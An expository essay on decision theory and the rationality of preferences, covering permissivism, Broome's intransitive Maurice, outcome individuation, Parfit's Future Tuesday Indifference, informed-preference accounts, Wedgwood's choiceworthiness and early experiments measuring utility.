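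### The case for leaving ends alone

Permissivists can use the constructivists' comparison between consistent preferences and logically consistent beliefs, but it can't establish their view by itself. Someone who believes for no reason that the moon is hollow may be consistent and still unreasonable, because we also expect beliefs to fit the evidence. Preferences might have to meet a second standard too. Permissivists can answer with Hume's argument that evidence matters to a belief because it bears on whether the belief is true, while a bare preference can't be true or false.

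Permissivism also fits the way people use decision theory. In *Practical Reason and Preference*, Morris and Ripstein describe the traditional theory as holding that people act rationally if they pursue their ends effectively, given their beliefs. The theory requires a complete and transitive ranking of those ends, so people who want very different things can use it.

The essay *On expected utility, part 2* considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If saving nobody has a utility of 0 and saving one person a utility of 1, the gamble is better only if saving 1,000 people has a utility above 100. Someone who thinks each life adds the same amount puts it at 1,000 and should gamble, while someone who puts it at 50 should save the one. The essay concludes that maximising expected utility makes our choices consistent but doesn't determine what is "worth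 it", and that in some cases the world doesn't determine it either. Permissivists go further and hold that reason never determines what is worth it.

Members of LessWrong express this view with the slogan "the utility function is not up for grabs". According to LessWrong's *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, the constraints of decision theory exist to help people win, but they don't specify what counts as winning.

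The slogan is ambiguous, and two commenters read it differently in 2012 on the talk page of LessWrong's entry *The utility function is not up for grabs* (2009). DanielLC thought the slogan should say that the utility function *is* up for grabs. DanielLC argued that people have no choice about what to believe once their starting probabilities and evidence are fixed, but they can have their own utility function. Vladimir_Nesov replied that a utility function is like those starting probabilities, because a person can't change it and has to treat it as part of the problem.

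Both positions are permissivist, since neither allows criticism of a person's utilities from outside. They differ on whether people choose their utilities. The_Duck's advice that Metus's readers decide which option they prefer is closer to DanielLC's version. In Nesov's version, people have utilities before they make any such decision and could be wrong about them.

### Applying the view to torture-then-riches

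The_Duck told readers that they are allowed to prefer torture-then-riches to slaps with money. A permissivist can defend this without playing down the torture. Someone could know how bad the pain will be, know that they will feel it, and still prefer to endure it for the money. They would have made no factual error, and this single preference doesn't conflict with itself. On Hume's view, even a proof that torture-then-riches is worse for them wouldn't make the preference irrational, because people may prefer what they know to be the lesser good. The permissivist must also permit the preferences of Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who doesn't mind future agony as long as it falls on a Tuesday.

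The person who chooses the riches can still be mistaken, for example by believing that if Omega erases the memory of the pain, it will never have hurt. This is false, because the pain hurts while it lasts. If their preference depends on this belief, Hume would call the belief unreasonable. Once they give up the belief, they might choose the slaps or still want the riches, and a permissivist would accept either answer.

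A person's preferences might also be inconsistent, and other people can help them find this out. In the discussion under Metus's post, a commenter called Shmi was happy to choose the hell and the money. Asked whether they would also torture all of humanity for a finite time, make everyone forget it, and collect a small reward, Shmi said no, because they didn't presume to make decisions for others. Shmi then suggested a harder question, which was whether they would slightly inconvenience someone they disliked, and make that person forget it, for an astronomically large reward. Shmi would probably say yes, and others could then ask further questions to find where Shmi stops following the rule against deciding for others. Permissivists can therefore argue with people about their ends, as long as each argument starts from something the other person already prefers.

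A person can also be mistaken about what they want. LessWrong's entry on the slogan makes an exception for cases where "what you thought you wanted failed to reflect what you actually wanted". An earlier version made an exception only for logically contradictory wants, and Nesov widened it because beliefs about one's goals can make sense and still be inaccurate.

Someone who thinks that desires are real mental states can make this exception more easily than a constructivist, who has only the person's preferences to compare with what they say they want. The exception is also easy to broaden. If what someone "actually" wants is whatever they would want with full information, many sincere preferences turn out to be mistaken, and the view is no longer very permissive.

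### Maurice's circle

Permissivists won't criticise what people want, so they can criticise little except inconsistency. Broome argues that, on their view, a requirement of consistency rules nothing out. His example is Maurice, who chooses between visiting Rome, going mountaineering and staying at home.

| On offer | Maurice chooses | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
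| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, which violates transitivity. But his reasons make sense. He worries that it would be cowardly to stay home instead of climbing, but he doesn't worry about this when choosing Rome over climbing, because a trip to Rome seems cultured.

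The obvious way to defend him is to say that we described his options too crudely. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is just a quiet week. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a quiet week *and* an act of cowardice. If these are two outcomes, Maurice has four to rank, and there is no cycle:

home (Rome on offer) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering on offer).

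We can give them utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Maurice turns out to be an ordinary maximiser of utility.

The same defence works for people who seem much less sensible. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes an investor called Herb whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" and "Fiat instead of Renault" are separate outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

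With three options and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of choice between pairs. Transitivity normally rules out two of them, the cycles in each direction. Suppose we instead describe each option together with the alternative on offer. This gives six outcomes, such as "home when Rome was on offer" and "Rome when home was on offer", and each appears in only one of the three choices. We can then fit any of the eight patterns by giving the chosen outcome in each pair a utility of 1 and the rejected outcome a utility of 0, so transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choice.

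Other axioms have the same problem. The Allais choices famously appear to violate independence, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that such violations disappear if getting $1,000 from a risky gamble and getting it for certain count as different outcomes.

### Broome's dilemma

The axioms will be empty unless something limits how finely we can describe outcomes. Broome offers two ways to set a limit. One is his principle that outcomes count as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to count them as different but add *rational requirements of indifference*, which forbid a person to prefer one outcome to another if nothing about them justifies the preference. If reason required Maurice to be indifferent between his two ways of staying at home, the cycle would return. Home with Rome on offer would still be better than Rome, Rome better than mountaineering,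 and mountaineering better than home with mountaineering on offer, which would be exactly as good as home with Rome on offer. The two methods have much the same effect, since both prevent Maurice from using the difference to escape the cycle.

A permissivist can't use either method. If reason requires indifference between two outcomes, then a preference between them is irrational because of its content, however well it fits the person's other preferences. But Broome concludes that if permissivists reject all such requirements, they have to accept that "rationality allows a person to have any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever". A *practical* preference is one that a person could act on, so moderate Humeans would then be extreme Humeans about everything anyone could choose.

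According to Filipović, Broome thinks the description is legitimate if it picks out a difference that affects how good the outcome is. If turning down the mountains to stay at home really is cowardly, the two ways of staying at home aren't equally good, and Maurice may rationally prefer one to the other.

This standard is hard to apply. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his week at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly makes the week worse in the way that matters to Broome. If it does, Herb's hatred of certain pairs of shares may count too, since it is also a bad feeling about a rejected alternative. If it doesn't, Broome needs a list of the feelings that reason permits. Filipović also asks why Maurice should care about such a list when following it would mean turning down an option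 he values more.

These objections show that Broome's position has drawbacks, but they don't resolve the dilemma for permissivists, who still need to explain which cycles they can condemn.

They might appeal to exploitation, since a person with cyclical preferences seems open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the person poorer. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for a trip to Rome, then a little more to swap Rome for staying at home. The trader then offers him the mountaineering ticket again. Turning it down to stay at home would be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and ends up with the ticket he started with.

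Broome thinks we can't conclude anything about Maurice's rationality from this. By offering the mountains again, the trader takes away the comfortable week at home that Maurice paid for and replaces it with a cowardly one. Broome compares this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović objects that the trader doesn't trick Maurice or know anything he doesn't, and that money pumps are supposed to show the danger of exactly this kind of trade. Whichever is right, we can't use the money pump to decide how to describe outcomes. A trader can exploit Maurice even if his finely described preferences are transitive, so the argument shows that he is irrational only if we have already decided to count his two ways of staying at home as one.

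### Asking Maurice what he cares about

James Dreier tries to save moderate Humeanism by appealing to Maurice's own preferences, including those he could never act on. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home when only Rome was on offer", because mountaineering isn't available in that situation. But he can imagine staying at home without any cowardice and ask whether he would prefer that to climbing. Maurice's defence commits him to saying yes, because he prefers this kind of week at home to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. If he says no, his preferences are intransitive even when we describe them finely. According to Mamou, Dreier also thinks that Maurice is irrational if he has no feelings about which alternative he turned down and either hadn't noticed the cycle or had noticed it and didn't mind.

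This test can catch someone who contradicts themselves about Omega's offer. Suppose a person prefers torture-then-riches to slaps with money, slaps with money to the status quo, and the status quo to torture-then-riches. They try to escape the cycle by claiming that torture-then-riches is a different outcome when the alternative is slaps. Their other preferences then commit them to ranking torture-then-riches above the status quo if Omega would otherwise have slapped them, and below it if Omega would otherwise have left them alone. Most people would surely admit that the alternative makes no such difference to them. Dreier can then call them inconsistent by the standard of their own preferences alone.

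Joyce's rule that a description must include whatever matters to the agent has the same effect. If Maurice cares about looking like a coward, the description has to include this. If the person facing Omega doesn't care what the other option was, they can't cite it later as an excuse. Thoma treats Joyce's rule and Dreier's as equivalent, so any limit on one also applies to the other.

The view is limited because its rules only work if people have preferences they could never act on. Someone who takes preferences to be judgements can accept this, since we can judge imaginary situations, but Broome's example of the orange and the apple showed that someone who defines preference by choice can't. Buchak points out that if the theorist can fill in these preferences freely, nobody will ever violate the axioms. Broome's charge that the rules are empty is therefore correct if preference is defined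 by choice.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test can give the wrong result. In Mamou's example, a woman called Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She picks mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she picks home over Rome because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no special liking for "home when Rome was on offer", and would still rather ski. If we ask her only Maurice's question, she fails the test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as his.

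The objection works against a test that only asks about home. For Mauricette, the outcome that changes is Rome, so her ranking is

Rome (mountaineering on offer) ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome (home on offer).

These preferences are transitive, and Dreier's rule allows them because she really does prefer one way of visiting Rome to the other. Mamou sees that Dreier could reply by testing every such preference, but thinks this would demand too much. With three options, there are six fully described outcomes and fifteen pairs to compare, only three of which anyone could actually face. With ten options, there are 4,005 pairs, only 45 of which anyone could face, and nobody could check them all. But whether people are consistent doesn't depend on whether they can check, so this is a stronger objection to Dreier's rule as a method for making decisions than as an account of what consistency is.

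Filipović objects that Herb passes. He likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he can sincerely say that he prefers "Fiat instead of Renault" to both Volkswagen and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". Adding these imaginary preferences doesn't make his investments look any less circular, and other people with cyclical preferences could say much the same.

Permissivists have a better answer to Herb's case than Filipović allows, because consistency isn't their only constraint. Herb's sole aim is a higher return, and the return on a Fiat share doesn't depend on which other share he could have bought. Either he believes that it does, which is a false belief about means, or he is choosing badly for the end he says he has. Both are mistakes by Hume's own principles. But if Herb also cares for its own sake about which shares he turns down, permissivists have to say that his preferences are odd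 but rational. People who find that absurd probably have a standard for preferences that goes beyond consistency.

### Leaving the description to the agent

The philosopher Philip Pettit suggests that outcomes are different only if they differ in some property that the agent desires or wants to avoid. "Home when mountaineering was on offer" has the property of being cowardly, which Maurice hates. The availability of an alternative doesn't create a new outcome unless it brings a property that the agent cares about. This makes it harder to invent excuses than it is under Dreier's rule because, as Thoma explains, caring about a property must be more than having a preference between outcomes. A realist about desire can accept this, but someone who thinks there is nothing to desire beyond preferences can't. The rule is still Humean, since people may care about any property at all. If Herb hates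 the property of being bought instead of a Volkswagen, Pettit's rule permits his preferences.

Mamou's own defence is that Broome wrongly expects decision theory to settle how a problem should be described. Anyone who applies the theory has to assume that the description already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can claim that the list of three outcomes is complete, or that the list of four is, but not both. His preferences are irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. Mamou holds that decision theory and moderate Humeanism apply only once someone has settled on a description, and that we need a separate theory to determine which description is right.

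Mamou illustrates the division with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. People usually prefer saving 200 people for certain to a 1/3 chance of saving all 600, but they also usually prefer a 1/3 chance that nobody dies to 400 people dying for certain. Theorists normally call this pattern inconsistent because the two pairs of options involve the same numbers of deaths. Mamou replies that it is inconsistent only if "being saved" and "not dying" mean the same thing to the people choosing.

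This is correct, but if people can say that the wording matters to them, permissivists lose one of the best-known examples of inconsistency. Permissivists can reply that most people, once they see that the numbers match, wouldn't claim to care about the wording, and so would count as inconsistent under Joyce's rule. Anyone who insisted that they did care would count as inconsistent only if there were a requirement to be indifferent to the wording.

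Changing the formal theory doesn't help either. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of staying at home is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of its more specific versions, so it stays the same however finely we divide it. Suppose Maurice gives Rome a desirability of 2, mountaineering 1, and home 3 without cowardice and 0 with it. If he thought the two versions of home equally likely, home would be worth 1.5 and there would be no cycle. But Maurice knows what the alternative is. If the alternative is Rome, staying at home isn't cowardly and is worth 3. If the alternative is mountaineering, staying at home is cowardly and is worth 0. He therefore still chooses in a circle, and we still have to ask whether he is entitled to care about the difference between the two versions of home.

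Mamou admits that someone could argue against Humeanism at the earlier stage, where we settle on a description. Filipović makes that argument. If the separate theory allows any difference that matters to the agent, the same interests determine how outcomes are divided and ranked, so hardly anyone will be inconsistent. If the theory rules out some of these differences, it limits what people may rationally care about. In both cases, Broome's dilemma now applies to the separate theory. Mamou's defence supports permissivism only as a claim about what follows from a given description, which Broome never really disputed.

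Filipović proposes dividing outcomes less finely. On this proposal, an outcome is something a person can choose or exchange regardless of what else is on offer. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are still different outcomes, because someone can end up with either regardless of the alternatives, but staying at home is a single outcome for Maurice, whatever the alternative. His preferences are then intransitive but may still be rational, because on this view transitivity is required only in some kinds of situation. If he finds all three options acceptable, he can take the first one he is offered. This makes sense of Maurice's preferences, but a permissivist who accepts it needs to say which situations allow cyclic preferences, and it is hard to see how to do that without judging whether people's reasons for those preferences are good.

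Broome's argument is therefore most damaging to permissivists who think that preferences are patterns of choice. Those who think that preferences are judgements can still call people irrational for contradicting themselves, but they have to tolerate anyone who sincerely cares about strange differences. They could avoid this result by accepting a requirement of indifference, but they would have to give up the claim that no preference is irrational because of its content. Even then, they wouldn't have shown that The_Duck was wrong about torture-then-riches. Requirements of indifference apply only to outcomes that don't differ in any way worth caring about, and torture followed by a fortune differs enormously from two slaps and a few coins. To show that a person who prefers the torture is irrational, a critic would have to argue that there is more reason to prefer the slaps.

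## The view that some preferences are mistaken

Critics of permissivism have proposed three ways a preference could be mistaken. It might be irrational because of what it is a preference for. It might be one the person would give up if they knew more. Or it might rank a worse outcome above a better one.

### Agony on a Tuesday

In 1984 Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he doesn't care about any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will be far worse, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

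The man can satisfy every axiom at the time he makes his choice. He might give mild pain on Wednesday a utility of −1 and any pain on a future Tuesday a utility of 0, and rank all lotteries between such outcomes by expected utility. A realist about utility could suppose we measured his desires and found exactly these strengths. This would show that the utility function is really his, but not that he ought to have it, so a realist can still be a permissivist.

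Parfit thought the man was irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Parfit used "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He thought few actual desires were irrational in this way. People who love cold showers or hate the squeak of chalk aren't making a mistake. Even someone who picks the worse of two pains may have a good reason, such as penance or a wish to become tougher.

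Parfit's other examples are closer to ordinary life. Many people care less about a pain the further away it is. Parfit imagined a man with a cruder version of this bias, who cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. The only reason he could give is that the longer ordeal is more than a year away.

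According to Latham, Miller and colleagues, philosophers typically think that a bias towards the near is impermissible, and one objection is that it is arbitrary. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson disagreed in 2011. According to their abstract, timing may be a *neutral* ground for a preference, even if it isn't a rational one. Preferences about timing might then be like preferences between flavours, which Parfit himself exempted from criticism.

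Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to Parfit's example. She argued that a coherent person with this indifference isn't obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two versions of the man she considered and disputes her conclusion.

In one version his preferences change at midnight. He doesn't mind the operation when he books it, but on Tuesday he minds and tries to get out of it. It is almost as if a new agent takes over his body every Tuesday, so we may be reacting to the harm that one agent does to another. In the other version he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and suggests that some bizarre evolutionary history gave him a weekly cycle. He still feels pain on Tuesdays but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be from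 the pain of hot coals. He doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so it makes sense for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

The post objects that Indy may be responding only to how pain feels to him. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped caring about pain. The post therefore proposes a test in which the day makes no difference to the experience. Indy must choose whether a machine will give him intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the operators will first brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday, so that his detachment doesn't protect him. If he chooses Wednesday, he wants to avoid suffering like everyone else and was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If he still chooses Tuesday, he can't defend the choice by saying that he won't really suffer.

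This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man, who does suffer on Tuesdays. But it doesn't show that someone who chooses intense suffering on Tuesday, knowing what it will be like, is making a mistake. The post relies on the intuition that such a person is irrational, and a permissivist will either not share this intuition or not trust it.

In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel (2011) looks for a criticism of indifference to pain on future Tuesdays that a follower of Hume could accept. Sobel is a subjectivist, who thinks that people's reasons ultimately come from what they happen to favour. Michael Smith had argued that this indifference rests on an arbitrary distinction, which makes a person's desires less coherent and unified. Parfit answered that we can call the distinction arbitrary only if we already accept that a pain's mildness is a reason to care less about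 it and its date is not. He thought that subjectivists weren't entitled to such claims about what is worth caring about.

Sobel thinks subjectivists can use a different principle, which he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. Under this principle, if a person will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday Parfit's man will badly want the pain to stop, so he has a reason now not to book the operation. Sobel compares the principle to transitivity because both rule out some sets of preferences without favouring any particular goal. If accepting the principle means that he no longer counts as a subjectivist, Sobel would rather give up the label than the principle.

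The principle still goes beyond permissivism, because Sobel can criticise the man's present preferences even though they are consistent. It also gives the right result for Indy, who won't mind the pain when it comes. But it doesn't settle whether to accept Omega's offer. The person has a reason to refuse, because during the hell they will want to escape more than they have ever wanted anything, and a reason to accept, because afterwards they will be glad of the money. We would need a further principle to weigh these reasons against each other.

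If Parfit is right, many utility functions could be correct, since he rules out only those that treat outcomes differently for no good reason. We could look for this fault by changing one detail of an outcome at a time, such as the day of an operation, and asking what justifies the change in utility. The permissivist replies that justifications have to end somewhere. Parfit agrees that nobody needs a reason to dislike a sensation, so the permissivist asks why anyone should need a reason to prefer one future pain to another.

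Even if Parfit is right, his verdict doesn't automatically extend to torture-then-riches. The fortune is a reason to accept *some* pain, so a critic of choosing torture-then-riches has to show that the fortune isn't reason enough for this much pain, whether or not forgetting makes the pain matter less.

### What a better-informed person would want

Other philosophers and economists have tried to find mistakes in preferences without judging their content. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant information to mind. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the right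 state of mind to choose.

Peter Railton refined this view in 1986 by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Someone who knows every road doesn't need a map, but would want a lost version of themselves to have one.

On these theories, the correct utility function is the one we would build from the informed person's preferences (or, for Railton, from their preferences on the actual person's behalf). Nobody can consult such a person, but we can get closer to their view by learning more. Someone considering Omega's offer, for example, could talk to people who have survived torture and people who suddenly became rich.

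Sobel uses a similar idea to compare pleasures and pains. He imagines a version of the person who has had each experience and remembers it accurately, and asks which one this person prefers for how it feels. The condition "for how it feels" matters because someone who has never felt serious pain might briefly want it for its novelty, as the philosopher Roger Crisp points out. Sobel replies that this person wants novelty, not the feeling of pain. He also notes that we trust preferences most in matters of taste, where people usually know what the options are like.

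But information may not remove every strange preference. The 19th-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people often foresee a pain without feeling it in advance. Sobel thinks an accurate impression of the pain would make most people who ignore their future suffering start to care about it, but Sidgwick thought it wouldn't change everyone. Parfit's man might know exactly what Tuesday's agony will be like and book the operation anyway. In that case his preference passes the test of full information, and anyone who still thinks it irrational has to object to its content.

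The philosopher Connie Rosati and others have also doubted that anyone could take in everything the informed person has to know and still judge it from a single point of view. Some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, someone who knows first-hand what it is like to have always been rich can't also know first-hand how it feels to become rich after a lifetime of poverty, because wealth wouldn't be new to them.

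We could imagine that the person lives through each life in turn, with no memory of the others, and gets all the memories back at the end. But those memories might change what they care about when they compare the lives. A person who vividly remembered Omega's hell might give up anything to avoid pain, or might have become so hardened that pain hardly troubled them. It isn't clear that we should use either attitude to judge the preferences of someone who has never been there.

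Another objection is that different routes of reflection may lead to different preferences. Suppose one version of a person spends a year with survivors of torture, then a year with people whom money rescued from misery. Another version does the same in reverse order. Both have the same information, but the first might judge what they hear about money in light of what the survivors told them, while the second might see torture as one more misery that money can make up for. The first could give torture-then-riches a utility of −100, and the second +50. Unless one order is better than the other, there are two correct utility functions or none. A defender of informed preference could count only the preferences that every good route leads to, but these might not include any preference about Omega's offer.

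In reply to Shmi, in the discussion under Metus's puzzle, Vladimir Nesov asked how anyone could know with any certainty what is better for them in the less clear cases. Nesov added that if Shmi did have a process for finding out, Shmi should be able to help other people apply it, even if it gave them different answers.

Nesov's argument challenges people who treat their first reaction as final and also say that it tells them what is *better* for them, though it doesn't show that there is a correct answer to find. A commenter on *Against utility functions*, another post from the same community, went further, arguing that having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational, and that we shouldn't act as if we had utility functions until we know how to derive ones "that aren't wrong". This is sensible advice for someone tempted to do something drastic because of a number they made up.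 It is less useful to someone who faces Omega and has to choose even without a utility function.

Such a person might try to handle their uncertainty by averaging. Suppose they set the status quo at 0 and slaps with money at 1, and think the correct utility of torture-then-riches is equally likely to be −100 or +50. The average is −25, far below the status quo. But the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so we could rescale both functions to run from 0 to 1 before averaging.

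| Outcome | First function, rescaled | Second function, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture-then-riches | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Status quo | 0.990 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Slaps with money | 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Now torture-then-riches ranks slightly *above* the status quo. Each rescaled function represents the same preferences as before, so those preferences don't determine which average to use. The person needs a further fact about how a unit on one scale compares with a unit on the other.

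Permissivists can accept much of the informed-preference view, because full information removes the false beliefs that Hume already let us criticise without ruling out any goal. But they may object when a theorist tells people to follow preferences they don't have and might never acquire. If someone knows all the facts about torture but hasn't pictured them vividly, it isn't obvious that they have made a mistake.

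Bernard Williams tried to justify the demand for accurate information by claiming that everyone who deliberates has an interest in it. Sobel rejects this justification. He thinks the standard for good deliberation doesn't depend on what a person wants, and that what they would want after such deliberation determines their reasons even if they don't care. This makes the standard firmer, but a permissivist will ask where its authority comes from.

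### How good the outcome is

A third standard for a utility function is how good the outcomes are. Although Broome objects to using "utility" for both preferences and wellbeing, he did a great deal to connect expected utility with goodness. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he applied the axioms to the relation "better than" instead of to preferences. The transitivity of "better than" holds whatever people want.

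If "better than" satisfies the other axioms, we can construct a utility function from it in the usual way. On a scale from torture-then-riches at 0 to slaps with money at 1, the status quo might get 100/101, as it did for The_Duck's first agent, but the number would now represent a fact about goodness. Preferences that imply a different number would not match how good the outcomes are.

Such a function also measures *amounts* of goodness if one lottery is better than another exactly when its average goodness is higher, which Broome was inclined to accept. On his approach, only one utility function is correct, apart from the choice of zero and unit. No instrument could detect it, so we would have to find it by thinking about what makes a life or an experience good, and how much.

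Ralph Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues that followers of Hume can't avoid appealing to goodness, even on their own account of rational choice. They think that a rational choice maximises expected utility, and that utility measures how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Wedgwood asks what mental state a preference is supposed to be, and considers liking one thing more than another, choosing it over the other, and judging it to be better.

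Likings often conflict. A person might like a friend's company because the friend is witty and dislike it because the friend is callous. A reader might be drawn to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* by its ideas and put off by its hundreds of pages of earnest prose. Such mixed feelings are perfectly rational, but they rank reading the book both above and below not reading it. A Humean could reply that a preference is a desire *all things considered*. Wedgwood answers that such a state must be able to result from reasoning, so it is really a choice or a judgement. This answer seems hasty, because someone who is both hungry and tired may find that they want food more than sleep without having judged that food would be better.

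Wedgwood's argument about choices uses Broome's example of someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the church. Neither seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because adding $500 to the army salary wouldn't make the army better than the church. A rational person with only these two options may therefore regard both as eligible. If the army with the extra $500 is also on offer, the ordinary army career is no longer eligible, but the church still is. Wedgwood defines a preference as a readiness to count one option as eligible and not the other. On this definition, the person now prefers the church to the ordinary army career, although they didn't before.

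A utility function gives each career a single number, whatever else is on offer, so it can't represent both attitudes. We could avoid this by counting "the army when a better-paid army career is on offer" as a separate outcome. But Wedgwood points out that the representation theorems need the same outcomes to appear in many different lotteries.

A Humean could avoid the problem by defining preference only in terms of choices between two options. Wedgwood himself describes how some theorists represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. On their approach, a person prefers one option to another if every function in the set ranks it higher, and may choose any option that at least one function ranks top. The following two functions are enough for his example.

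| | Army | Army with $500 more | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Second function | 10 | 11 | 0 |

If only the ordinary army career and the church are on offer, the person may choose either, because the first function ranks the church higher and the second ranks the army career higher. If all three careers are on offer, the person may choose the church or the better-paid army career, but not the ordinary army career. These are the choices Wedgwood thinks rational. Yet the person never prefers the church to the ordinary army career, because the second function ranks the church lower.

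The Humean has to give up the idea that every rational person has a unique utility function. Wedgwood separately argues against this idea, at least for those who think that utility only summarises preferences. The theorems can guarantee a unique function only if a person has infinitely many preferences. Representing the objects of each preference takes some mental effort, so a finite mind can't have infinitely many preferences, and no one can be rationally required to do the impossible.

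Wedgwood's remaining candidate is a judgement about which option is better. People can be more or less confident of such judgements, and he shows that they shouldn't simply choose the option that is more likely to be better. To put numbers on his example, suppose someone is 51% confident that A is better than B by 1 unit, and 49% confident that B is better than A by 100 units. B's expected advantage is

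0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49,

so they should choose B, although A is probably better. They are following the option's *expected goodness*, which is an average of how good it might be, weighted by their confidence in each possibility.

If we define preferring A to B as expecting more goodness from A, preferences will be transitive and satisfy the other coherence axioms, because expected values do. But Wedgwood argues that this makes preference and utility redundant, since the person could choose by expected goodness without mentioning either. He compares this to defining preference as expecting more money. That definition also guarantees transitivity, but it implies that no rational person would pay more for insurance than they expected to get back.

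Wedgwood's view could help someone who is unsure whether torture-then-riches is worth −100 or +50. If both numbers are guesses about one quantity of goodness, measured on one scale, averaging them makes sense. If they only represent two possible sets of preferences, the average depends on how we choose the scales.

Wedgwood's theory works only for some kinds of goodness. Suppose someone can have 100 units of something good for certain, or an even chance of 201 units or none. The gamble has the higher average, at 100.5 units, yet it seems rational to take the 100. Wedgwood concludes that rational choice must maximise the expectation of a special kind of goodness, made to fit the theory, which he calls *choiceworthiness*. To handle the example of the army and the church, choiceworthiness must sometimes leave two options unranked, and the comparison between two options must sometimes depend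 on which others are available. So on his view, no single utility function is correct for every choice.

Choiceworthiness also brings back a form of the guidance problem. If we can tell how choiceworthy an option is only by finding out whether it is rational to choose it, we can't use choiceworthiness to decide what is rational. Wedgwood accepts that his account is incomplete and that the concept needs much more investigation. People do have views about what makes options worth choosing, so the problem may not defeat his account, but those views don't supply a unit for measuring choiceworthiness.

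Wedgwood asks what authority our preferences have over what we should do, and a permissivist can ask the same about goodness. Hume allowed people to prefer what they know to be the lesser good. A less strict permissivist might criticise someone who wants torture-then-riches while agreeing that it is the worse outcome, because their preferences conflict with their own judgement. This criticism doesn't require taking a side on torture.

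The_Duck's second agent is the harder case if they give torture-then-riches a utility of +50 because they sincerely judge it to be good. If there are facts about how good such a life is, even a permissivist might have to admit that the +50 depends on a false judgement. To avoid this, the permissivist could deny that there are such facts, or say that the agent would want the torture and the riches regardless of them.

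## What happens when people's utilities are measured

The_Duck's agents disagree about torture-then-riches, but each has a definite break-even chance and sticks to it, which real people may not do. If someone's answer changes each time we ask, or depends on how we ask, a constructivist has no single set of preferences to summarise, and a realist can't simply infer the strength of a desire from what the person says. Researchers have been trying to measure people's utilities since the late 1940s, and their results show how settled people's preferences are.

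### Poker dice and nonsense syllables

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, ran an early experiment at Harvard in 1949. Moscati describes in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* how they gave ten undergraduates and five members of the National Guard a dollar per session to gamble with. The subjects looked at a poker hand, such as 66431, and decided whether to risk 5¢ on beating it with a roll of five dice. They knew the odds and the prize.

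Mosteller and Nogee gave the status quo a utility of 0 and losing 5¢ a utility of −1. They then varied the prize until the subject was indifferent between betting and not betting. With a 1/6 chance of winning, this means that

1/6 × u(prize) + 5/6 × (−1) = 0,

so the prize has a utility of 5. Someone who valued money in proportion to its amount would be indifferent at a prize of 25¢. A more cautious person would want a bigger one.

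Indifference is hard to observe, so Mosteller and Nogee counted subjects as indifferent to a bet if they accepted it half the times it was offered. They took this idea from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had noticed that people comparing the brightness of two lights don't always give the same answer. A realist can say that the desire stays the same while the person's judgement of it wavers. A constructivist has to summarise how often people choose each option instead of a fixed ranking. Both can accept the wavering, but it conflicts with the axioms, which assume that a person who prefers one lottery to another does so every time.

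Mosteller and Nogee drew a utility curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk, while the guardsmen tended to seek it. When Mosteller and Nogee used the curves to predict choices between more complicated bets, they found the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though generally in the right direction.

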